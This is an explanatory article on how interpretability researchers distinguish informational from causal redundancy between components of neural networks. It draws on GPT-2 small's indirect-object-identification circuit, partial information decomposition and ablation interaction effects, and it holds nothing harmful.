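# Informational redundancy and causal redundancy in neural networks

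## What redundancy means for parts of a neural network

Parts of a neural network can be redundant in two senses. Two parts are informationally redundant if they carry the same information while the trained network runs normally. They are causally redundant if one can keep some behaviour going after an experimenter removes the other. Researchers measure informational redundancy by recording the network's activity and causal redundancy by interfering with the network, and the two measurements can disagree.

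Much of the detailed evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A good deal of it comes from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by current standards. Researchers keep studying it because they understand its internals unusually well.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A transformer does this by keeping a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. The vector starts out encoding the token and its place in the text, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers influence one another only through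 what they add to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including that token, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum of the resulting vectors, and adds it to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feedforward layers, work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix to produce a vector of the stream's size. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together.

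After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are almost a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them, leaving normalisation aside, as

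logits = (starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

so that one can read off how much each head adds directly to the score of any word.

The "almost" is due to layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each attention and MLP layer and before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one head's output changes the scale of every other head's output, even if the other heads' computations stay the same. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows the same for a model that uses a close variant of this operation. The model's logits are linear in the layer outputs only while the divisor stays fixed.

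From here on, "component" means any part of the network whose output an experimenter can record and replace, usually one attention head. The "intact model" is the trained network running without intervention.

### Indirect object identification

To ask whether two heads are redundant, one needs a behaviour for them to be redundant at. The usual choice is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced as a test case. The model receives a sentence such as:

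"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit margin, the score for the correct name minus the score for the competing one (they call it the logit difference). Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and "Mary" outscored "John" 99.3 percent of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The correct name's probability averaged only 49 percent, though, because other words compete for the slot as well. Accuracy on the task therefore depends a lot on what counts as a success: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts it at 79.7 percent for the same model.

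Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream, which signals that the name has appeared before. Induction heads produce much the same signal by attending to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous token heads have already recorded the preceding word. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and make the name mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the stream, which directly raises Mary's logit.

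The three name mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. The seventh class, the backup name movers, takes over the copying only when the regular name movers are removed.

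The three name mover heads look like an obvious case of duplication, because they are close together in the network and all appear to write the same word. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues also tested whether they copy names in general, by passing the vector found at a name through each head's matrices and checking whether that name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95 percent of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

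### Shared information

To say how much two components have in common, researchers use mutual information. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent. The result is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

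If X is a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1, and Y is an exact copy, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each with probability ½. Independent flips would give each pair a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. Each pair therefore contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit to the mutual information, for a total of 1 bit. If Y were a separate coin flip, every fraction would equal 1 and every logarithm 0, so the mutual information would be 0.

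Informational redundancy is defined relative to a target, the variable that the information is about, such as the correct answer or the model's output. Without a target, two heads that both encode the length of the sentence would count as redundant, even though the length has no bearing on who got the drink. Suppose the correct name is Mary or John with equal chance, and heads A and B each reveal which. Each head carries 1 bit about the target, and the pair together still carries only 1 bit, so their information about the target is completely redundant. Real heads output long vectors whose information overlaps only in part. Partial information decomposition (PID) is a family of methods for splitting that information into redundant, unique and synergistic portions. Synergistic information is available only from both heads together.

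All of these quantities depend on which inputs the researcher runs. If the answer to every sentence in the dataset were Mary, there would be no uncertainty about the target to reduce, so both heads would carry 0 bits about it.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Mutual information is measured by observing a network, whereas removing a component is an intervention, and the theory of causal models strictly distinguishes the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the difference with a gas grill. On a lit grill, the knob sets the gas level, the gas level sets the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If you see a low flame, you can infer that the knob is on low. If you instead force the flame low while the knob is on high, the meat still comes out rare, but you can no longer infer the knob's setting from the flame. Intervening on a variable disconnects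 it from its usual causes and leaves the system's other causal rules unchanged.

P(Y | A = a) is the probability of Y among the cases where A happens to equal a. In a network, this means selecting the inputs on which a head produced the output a. P(Y | do(A = a)) is the probability of Y when someone sets A to a, whatever value it would otherwise have had. In a network, this means keeping the input as it is, overwriting the head's output with a, and letting the later layers recompute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention, in which a constant replaces the function that normally computes the variable.

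Two components can be informationally redundant without being causally redundant, as a toy network shows. Its input X is a fair bit, and components A and B both copy it. In one version of the network, the output is just B. In the other, the output is "A or B", which equals 1 if either component does. In both intact versions, X, A, B and the output always agree, so A and B carry the same 1 bit about the output, and recordings cannot tell the versions apart. Setting B to 0 does distinguish them. In the first version, the output is then always 0, which is wrong half the time, even though A still carries the right answer. In the second, the output stays correct because A still copies X.

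Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that early interpretability research took a head's attention pattern as an explanation of what the model was doing. Then in 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that drastically different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and researchers turned to intervening on heads. They are in a far better position to do so than most scientists who study causes. McGrath and colleagues point out that a neural network's causal model is known down to the last parameter, and that experimenters can read every variable and intervene as often as they like. The main difficulty is working out what the parameters mean.

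### Removing a component

One cannot literally take a head out of a transformer, since the later layers need some vector to work with. Ablation therefore means replacing a component's output with a value that removes what it conveys about the current input. There are three common replacement values:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of reference inputs.
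- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component had on another input, drawn at random.

Activation patching also replaces a component's output with its output on another input, but the experimenter picks that input on purpose. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the component handles something about the landmark. Saving the output from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead test whether the component handles the language of the text. Some papers use "resample ablation" and "activation patching" to mean the same thing.

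Replacement values differ in what they delete. Zero has no special status inside a network, and Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant offset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove less, deleting the information that varies across the reference inputs and keeping whatever is constant. The results therefore depend on the choice of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name and averaging over those would have preserved that clue.

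Mean and resample ablation also measure slightly different things. In mean ablation, the model runs once with the head's output replaced by an averaged vector, which may not resemble any output the head ever produces. Resample ablation instead uses outputs that did occur, running the model many times and averaging the effects. McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling for that reason, but found single draws so noisy that they needed a fairly large sample.

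### The two definitions

| | Informational redundancy | Causal redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Information about a target that each of two components carries in the intact model | The capacity of one component to preserve a behaviour after the removal of another |
| How to measure it | Record both outputs over many inputs | Replace outputs, rerun the model and compare its behaviour |
| What the result depends on | The target and the inputs | The behaviour, the inputs and the replacement value |
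| What it would mean for two name movers | Either head's output reveals that the answer is Mary | With one head ablated, the other keeps Mary ahead of John |

The typical sign of causal redundancy, which Kadem and Zheng describe, is that removing either of two components does little damage but removing both does a lot. Testing one component at a time misses this, and testing combinations takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, each of which needs its own ablation run over the dataset, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially. Recording the heads' outputs takes much less compute, because one pass over the data captures all 144 at once.

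Informational redundancy does not guarantee causal redundancy. In the toy network, A held the answer, but the output did not depend on A. Training might rarely produce networks like that, though, and if two heads both hold the answer, removing one leaves the answer in the other. It would be convenient if informational redundancy helped predict causal redundancy in real trained models. Testing whether components that carry the same information tend to compensate for each other's removal requires a good measure of each kind of redundancy.

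## Measuring the information that components share

Partial information decomposition measures how much of the information two heads carry about a target is shared, which mutual information does not measure directly. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the method.

### Three equations, four unknowns

Take two heads, A and B, and a target T. Let R be the redundant information about T, U_A and U_B the information unique to each head, and S the synergistic information. None of the four can be negative, and they have to add up to quantities that a researcher can estimate from recordings:

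I(T; A) = R + U_A

I(T; B) = R + U_B

I(T; A, B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

The left side of the last line treats the two heads' outputs as one combined variable. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

I(T; A, B) − I(T; A) − I(T; B) = S − R

so the mutual informations only determine the difference between synergy and redundancy. Researchers had used this difference as a measure of synergy for years, as Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate information measures*, recount. But a difference of zero could mean that the heads have no redundancy and no synergy, or that they have a lot of both.

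Calculating the four parts requires a definition of one of them, after which the other three follow. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus, partly because some of the properties people want from a redundancy measure contradict each other.

A common and very simple choice is minimum mutual information (MMI):

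R = min{ I(T; A), I(T; B) }

Under minimum mutual information (MMI), redundancy is the amount of information the less informative head carries about the target. The less informative head therefore never has unique information, and synergy is whatever the pair carries beyond the more informative head. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing in static and dynamical Gaussian systems*, justified MMI by showing that several earlier definitions reduce to this formula when all the variables are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed) and the target is a single number. For other kinds of data, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, treat MMI as an upper bound on redundancy.

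### Four worked cases

In all four cases below, A and B are fair bits. They are copies of each other in the first case and independent in the rest. The values are in bits. MMI gives zero unique information in every case.

| Target T | I(T; A) | I(T; B) | I(T; A, B) | MMI redundancy | MMI synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that A and B both copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
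| A OR B | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| The pair (A, B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows give the results one would hope for. The first is the earlier example of two heads that both reveal the name. The second is XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Knowing only A or only B leaves the result at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it.

With OR, T is 0 only if both heads output 0, so it equals 1 three quarters of the time. T therefore has 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and knowing both heads' outputs removes all of it. If A is 1, T must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. If A is 0, T equals B, which leaves one bit. Knowing A alone thus leaves 0.5 bits on average, so A carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about T, and by symmetry so does B. The redundancy is therefore 0.311 bits, and the synergy is the remaining 0.5.

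MMI gives the wrong answer in the last row. The target has four equally likely values, so identifying one takes two bits. A provides the first bit and B provides the second, so they share nothing, yet MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy. The sensible answer is 1 bit of unique information for each head and zero for everything else, which also satisfies the three equations. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) raised this case against Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages, and which also gives 1 bit. Both formulas compare how much information the heads provide without accounting for whether it is the same information.

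No other formula using the same three mutual informations could fix this. Harder and colleagues include another example in which W, X and Y are independent fair bits, A consists of W and X, B consists of W and Y, and the target is W together with X XOR Y. The mutual informations are again 1, 1 and 2, but here the right answer is 1 bit of redundancy (W) and 1 bit of synergy (the XOR). A formula that uses only those three numbers must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

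Other measures use the full probability distributions. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) consider every joint distribution that preserves each head's joint distribution with the target. A's unique information is the smallest amount of information about the target that A adds to B in any of these distributions. When the target is the pair (A, B), the target determines both bits, so only one such distribution exists. In that distribution, A adds 1 bit to B, which leaves a redundancy of 0, as it should be.

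*Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) explains that a measure that gives zero redundancy for the pair cannot both allow redundancy between independent sources and guarantee that simplifying the target never increases redundancy. In the cases above, merging three of the pair's four values into a single "1" turns the pair into OR, so redundancy would rise from 0 to 0.311 as the target got simpler. MMI keeps the guarantee but gives the wrong redundancy for the pair.

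### Correlated heads and combining functions

The two copies and the OR case both contain redundancy, but for different reasons. Harder and colleagues call redundancy that is already present in the relationship between the sources source redundancy. The two copies have this kind, since I(A; B) is 1 bit whatever the target is. In the OR case I(A; B) is 0, and the overlap arises because a 1 from either head determines the result, which they call mechanistic redundancy. They do not offer a general way to separate the two kinds when both are present.

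Mechanistic redundancy is probably common in transformers, because heads add their outputs together. Harder and colleagues illustrate this effect with two independent dice numbered 0 to 5. The throws are partly redundant about their plain sum. But if one multiplies the first throw by 6 before adding, every total corresponds to exactly one pair of throws, and the redundancy disappears. A logit margin is more like the plain sum, so two heads that raise and lower it independently of each other can still count as partly redundant about it.

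This affects what to expect from an ablation. The toy network in the previous section also computed "A or B", but both components copied the same input, so setting B to 0 never changed the output. If A and B are independent, setting B to 0 changes the output whenever A is 0 and B is 1, which is a quarter of the time. Reporting I(A; B) alongside R is therefore useful. If R is high and I(A; B) is near zero, the two heads have some overlapping information about the target, but neither is a copy of the other.

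### What stands for a head

So far A and B have been single bits. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each token position, before a matrix expands them to the size of the residual stream. Estimating mutual information for 64 continuous numbers takes a lot of data, so researchers often replace the vector with something simpler.

One option is the vector's norm, or length. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the norm of every head's output at each step while models wrote 100-token responses. This keeps one number per head per token and discards the vector's direction, which carries most of the content. Suppose two name movers each write one vector for "Mary" and a different vector of equal length for "John". The full vectors share 1 bit about the name, but their norms share none. Urbina-Rodriguez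 and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. Using the norm can also create redundancy. If two heads both write longer vectors at the start of a sentence, their norms will share information about any target that depends on sentence position, even if the heads write unrelated things there.

Another option is to record where the head attends. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reduced each head to the positions that received its largest attention weights. This leaves out what the head copies from those positions. Two heads that always attend to the same token would look identical, even if one wrote the token's name into the stream and the other wrote its position. Also, if the correct name were always in the same place in the sentence, a name mover's attention would never vary. Its attention pattern would then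 carry 0 bits about the name, even though the name could be fully recovered from its output vector.

The choice of which parts of the network to include matters too. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also started from norms and compared the balance of synergy and redundancy across layers. With only the MLP contribution, the balance shifted gradually towards synergy with depth. When they added attention, a much sharper synergistic region appeared in the middle-to-late layers.

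### What the information is about

For indirect object identification, the obvious target is the correct name. If Mary and John are each correct half the time, two heads can share up to 1 bit about the name. The target could instead be whether the model succeeds. At the 99.3 percent success rate that Wang and colleagues measured, the uncertainty in this target is only 0.06 bits, which is the most that the same two heads can share about it, however similar they are.

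The logit margin is a richer target because it also measures how much higher one name's logit is than the other's. This extra information can be unrelated to the answer. If the margin is larger for common names, two heads that both encode how common the names are will carry redundant information about the margin, even if neither encodes which name is right.

Using the model's output as the target also changes how the analysis treats the model's mistakes. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the information that image and text inputs carry about a model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, without using the correct answers. In a study of heads, the same choice would count two heads that reliably steer the model to the same wrong answer as sharing information, even though they might share none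 about the true label.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the two heads' own norms at the next token as the target, and measured redundancy as shared information that stays shared from one step to the next. This can show that two heads' norms rise and fall together over time, but it does not connect the heads to any particular behaviour. Bouchaffra's pairwise measure is the mutual information between the heads themselves, with no separate target, so it also includes overlap that is irrelevant to the task.

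### Which prompts

The choice of prompts can create a link between a head and the target that is not in the model. Suppose one head writes the correct name and another tracks only whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. If Mary always appears before John in the dataset, "first" means Mary and "second" means John, so both heads carry 1 bit about the name and MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy. If the researcher randomises the order of the names, position no longer predicts the name. The second head's information about the name then falls to 0, and so does the redundancy, even though neither head has changed.

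Broad datasets have a similar problem. In a mixture of English and French text, the language of the prompt helps predict the next word. Any two heads that register the language will share that information, even if their other functions differ. Restricting the dataset to English removes this overlap, but it would also hide real redundancy between two heads whose function is to distinguish the languages.

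### From recordings to bits

After deciding all of this, a researcher must still estimate probabilities from a finite sample. The most direct way is to turn each output into a discrete code and count how often each code occurs. This fails badly when there are too many possible codes.

Bouchaffra's results for BERT, an older language model, look like an example. Across 500 maths word problems, nearly every pair of heads in the first layer had a mutual information of about 6.215. Bouchaffra reads this as high, uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, which is the result one gets when no code ever repeats. Each head then appears to have an entropy (total uncertainty) of ln 500, and so does the pair, because 500 distinct examples also give 500 distinct combinations. The estimate is

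ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500 ≈ 6.215

in natural units, or about 9 bits. Two completely unrelated heads would get the same score, as long as each had a different code for every example. The figure therefore gives no reason to think that these heads are redundant.

Shuffling the data is an easy way to check for this kind of error. It breaks any real relationship between the variables, so an estimate that stays high afterwards is an artefact. Shuffling would leave Bouchaffra's BERT figure unchanged if the codes were indeed all different. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) reports a similar comparison for student essays, using MMI to measure how far two premises overlap in predicting a claim. Redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token for the real pairings and 0.12 for shuffled ones.

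Fewer, wider bins make codes repeat, but they can erase information. If a head adds 0.1 to Mary's logit when the answer is John and 0.3 when it is Mary, splitting its values into "positive" and "negative" puts both in the same bin, and the measured information falls from 1 bit to 0. Vectors also need to be grouped. In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, for example, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) convert the vectors for a model's reasoning steps into discrete categories before decomposing them. Xiu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, partly because their estimates would otherwise have depended on how they grouped open-ended answers. They also avoided recording only the model's top answer. When a model is equally unsure about all the options, software that breaks ties by picking the first one makes the model look certain.

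A third approach assumes that the variables are Gaussian, so the information can be calculated from correlations alone. A head whose correlation with the target is r then carries ½ log₂(1 / (1 − r²)) bits about it. This approach needs far less data, but it misses any relationship that correlation doesn't capture. For example, if the margin is high whenever a head's output is far from its average in either direction, the correlation can be zero, and the estimate will then be 0 bits.

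Under MMI, the redundancy R alone can't show whether two heads duplicate each other, because R doesn't depend on the correlation between them. Suppose each head correlates with the logit margin at 0.5. R is 0.208 bits whether the heads are uncorrelated with each other or correlate at 0.5. Only the synergy changes, from 0.292 to 0.085 bits.

For high-dimensional vectors, Xiu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Bertschinger and colleagues' measure. This avoids binning and the Gaussian assumption, but the estimate depends on how well the networks train.

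### What could be decoded from each head

If a researcher has handled all of this well, an MMI redundancy of 0.5 bits between two heads means that an ideal decoder, given either head's output alone, could recover at least 0.5 bits about the target on average. Bertschinger and colleagues interpret their own measure similarly, saying that one source has unique information if an observer could make some decision better by seeing it than by seeing the other source.

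Averaging over prompts can give a positive redundancy for two heads that are never useful on the same prompt. Suppose A reveals the correct name on a random half of the prompts and outputs nothing useful on the rest, while B does the same on the other half. Each head carries 0.5 bits about the name, and together they carry 1 bit. MMI gives a redundancy of 0.5 bits. So does Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, because the two heads individually have the same statistical relationship to the target. Yet neither head could ever replace the other, because only one of them carries the answer on any given prompt.

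An ideal decoder can also use the output in any way, whereas the later layers of a trained model apply fixed weights. A decoder could recover the name equally well from a name mover or a negative name mover, and their information about it could be completely redundant, even though the two heads push the model in opposite directions. Liardi and colleagues point out more generally that different mechanisms can produce equivalent probability distributions, so no purely statistical measure can distinguish them. A high R therefore shows that the answer is available in both heads, but not that the later layers read it from both.

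## Measuring redundancy by removing components

To find out whether the later layers can take the answer from either of two heads, a researcher has to remove the heads and look at the output. Each pair takes four runs over the same prompts: the intact model, the model without A, the model without B, and the model without either. Let D be the damage, meaning how far a score such as the logit margin falls below its intact value. The interaction effect is

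Δ(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

or the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages. If the two heads contribute independently, the damages add up and Δ is 0.

### OR, AND and addition

Suppose A and B both output 1, and the replacement value is 0. The interaction then depends on how the next step combines them.

| Output | D(A) | D(B) | D(A, B) | Δ(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
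| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With OR, either component alone keeps the output at 1, so damage appears only when both are removed. A positive interaction therefore indicates that the components can substitute for each other, so each matters more once the other is missing. With AND, removing either component does all the damage, so adding the separate damages counts the same loss twice. A negative interaction therefore indicates that the components depend on each other.

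As with the information measures, the result depends on the inputs. If A is 1 and B is 0, removing A turns an OR gate off whether or not B is also removed, so Δ is 0. Averaged over the four input combinations, Δ for OR is only +¼.

That same dependence lets ablation handle a case where the information measures fail. Head A reveals the correct name on half the prompts, and head B reveals it on the other half. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever either head reveals the name. Removing A makes the model fail on half the prompts, removing B on the other half, and removing both on all of them. Δ is therefore 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, which is correct because neither head can replace the other.

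Trained models contain some pairs of components with positive interactions and others with negative ones. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Their score was the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the invalid ones. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and mean-ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so Δ is +0.216 and the two layers partly substitute for each other. The interaction between MLP 0 and MLP 2 was negative (−0.391), as one would expect if MLP 2 builds on what MLP 0 computes. Both signs stayed the same under resample ablation.

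### Reading the sign

Papers use different names for these signs. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) computes the same difference for attention heads and parts of the MLP layers in medical language models, but calls a negative value "redundancy" because the two kinds of damage overlap. Its clearest case is AlphaMed-8B, where the joint damage was about 24 percent smaller than the sum of the separate damages. But an AND gate also produces overlapping damage, even though neither of its inputs can stand in for the other. The AlphaMed-8B result is therefore not evidence of causal redundancy as defined here.

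A positive interaction can also mislead if one of the components hurts performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the negative name mover 10.7 raised the logit margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after they had removed S-inhibition head 8.6. The damage from removing 10.7 therefore went from −1.25 to −0.62, which makes the interaction +0.63. It is positive because 10.7 does less harm when 8.6 is gone, not because 10.7 substitutes for 8.6. Before calling a positive interaction redundancy, one should check that both components help with the task.

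Δ also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose Mary and John are the only candidates, the logit margin is 4, and two heads each contribute 2 of it. Δ measured on the margin is 0. Mary's probability is 0.982 at a margin of 4, 0.881 at a margin of 2 and 0.5 at a margin of 0. Removing one head therefore lowers the probability by 0.101 and removing both lowers it by 0.482, so Δ measured on the probability is +0.28. Accuracy is even less suitable, because it stays at 100 percent until the margin reaches 0. On the probability or accuracy scale, two heads whose contributions to the margin add up can look like substitutes.

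*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) measured accuracy and found what looks like very strong redundancy. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Some components mattered little when Ye removed them individually, even though they had large gradients, meaning that small changes to their weights had a large effect on the model's loss on the longer lists. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict.

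The ratio of 14 is the joint damage divided by the average damage from a single removal. It would exceed 1 even if the components' effects simply added up, because the joint ablation removes several components. Across the ten sorting models, 35 attention heads met Ye's criterion, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint ablation removed about that many, additive effects would have caused roughly 11 points of damage. The actual damage was about four times as large.

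Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, so some of the remaining gap could come from this all-or-nothing scoring. Results varied a lot between models. In one, removing the components together lowered accuracy from 73 percent to 0, though removing them individually slightly improved it on average. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and removing them together lowered it by 14, less than the sum of two average single removals. Redundancy is still a plausible explanation for the most extreme models, but the factor of 14 exaggerates it.

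### Conditional effects and larger groups

There is an equivalent way to write the interaction that makes substitution easier to see. The conditional ablation effect of B given A is the extra damage from removing B when A is already gone:

D(B | A) = D(A, B) − D(A)

Subtracting D(B) from this gives Δ(A, B). The interaction is therefore how much B's effect grows when A is removed and, by symmetry, how much A's effect grows when B is removed. In the OR gate, B's effect goes from 0 to 1.

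A and B can also be groups of heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. With no heads ablated, the logit margin on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
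| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Treating each class as one component gives Δ = 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The joint effect of the backups rises from 0.30 in the intact model to 1.02 when the name movers are removed, so the two classes substitute for each other.

The three name movers, which seemed to be duplicates, have almost no net interaction among themselves. This doesn't rule out that they can replace each other, because the backups could be compensating for them in all of these ablations.

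The interaction between two components can depend on which others are still in place. Suppose a gate's output is A OR B OR C, and all three inputs are 1. Removing any one or two of them does not change the output, so all three pairwise interactions are 0. Only removing all three turns the output off. If C is already missing, A and B form an ordinary OR gate, and their interaction is +1.

To account for such cases, one can define an interaction for a group T of any size, using the Möbius formula:

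Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of T, |R| is the number of components in R, and the damage from removing nothing is 0. For two components this is the formula from before. For three it is

Δ(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

which equals 1 for the three-input OR gate. If one counts the damage from removing a single component as its own first-order term, the terms for all the subsets of a group add up to the group's joint damage.

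The simple reading of the sign works only for pairs. In A AND B AND C, removing one, two or all three inputs lowers the output by 1, so the three-way term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, the same as for OR. Conditional effects still differ between the two gates. After A and B are removed, the effect of removing C rises from 0 to 1 in the OR gate and falls from 1 to 0 in the AND gate. Gong and colleagues prove that this change equals the sum of the interaction terms of every order that link C to the components already removed. A researcher can therefore measure the total without calculating each term.

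Removing more components can do less damage when the components depend on each other strongly enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the indirect object identification circuit with resample ablation. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing just the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so those heads help the intact model, but they push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

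Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. In GPT-2 small, testing all pairs takes 10,296 runs, and testing all triples would take another 487,344. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studied only ten heads, which have 1,024 possible combinations, to keep the problem manageable.

Measuring redundancy takes far fewer runs if the researcher already knows which components to remove first. If these are the three name movers, 141 other heads remain. Measuring each head's effect before and after removing the name movers takes two runs per head plus two reference runs, or 284 in total. Gong and colleagues use this shortcut to search for backup heads.

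### What single ablations miss

Many searches for important components remove them one at a time and keep those whose removal does damage. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this practice to the counterfactual theory of causation, which in its simplest form says that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. That test fails under overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that would each have been enough alone. If both inputs to an OR gate, A and B, are on, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a one-at-a-time search discards both.

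Making the removals cumulative only partly helps. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested several automatic search methods, including one called ACDC, on a tiny transformer containing an OR gate:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. None of the methods found both inputs. ACDC tries removing each connection in order and leaves it out permanently if the output barely changes. It therefore removes A, but removing B as well would change the output too much, so the final circuit contains only B. If ACDC tried B first, the circuit would contain only A.

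Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "noising", which patches outputs from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, from "denoising", which patches outputs from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, restoring either input brings the output back, so denoising them one at a time finds both, while noising them one at a time finds neither. The reverse holds for an AND gate, where restoring one input does nothing while the other is still corrupted.

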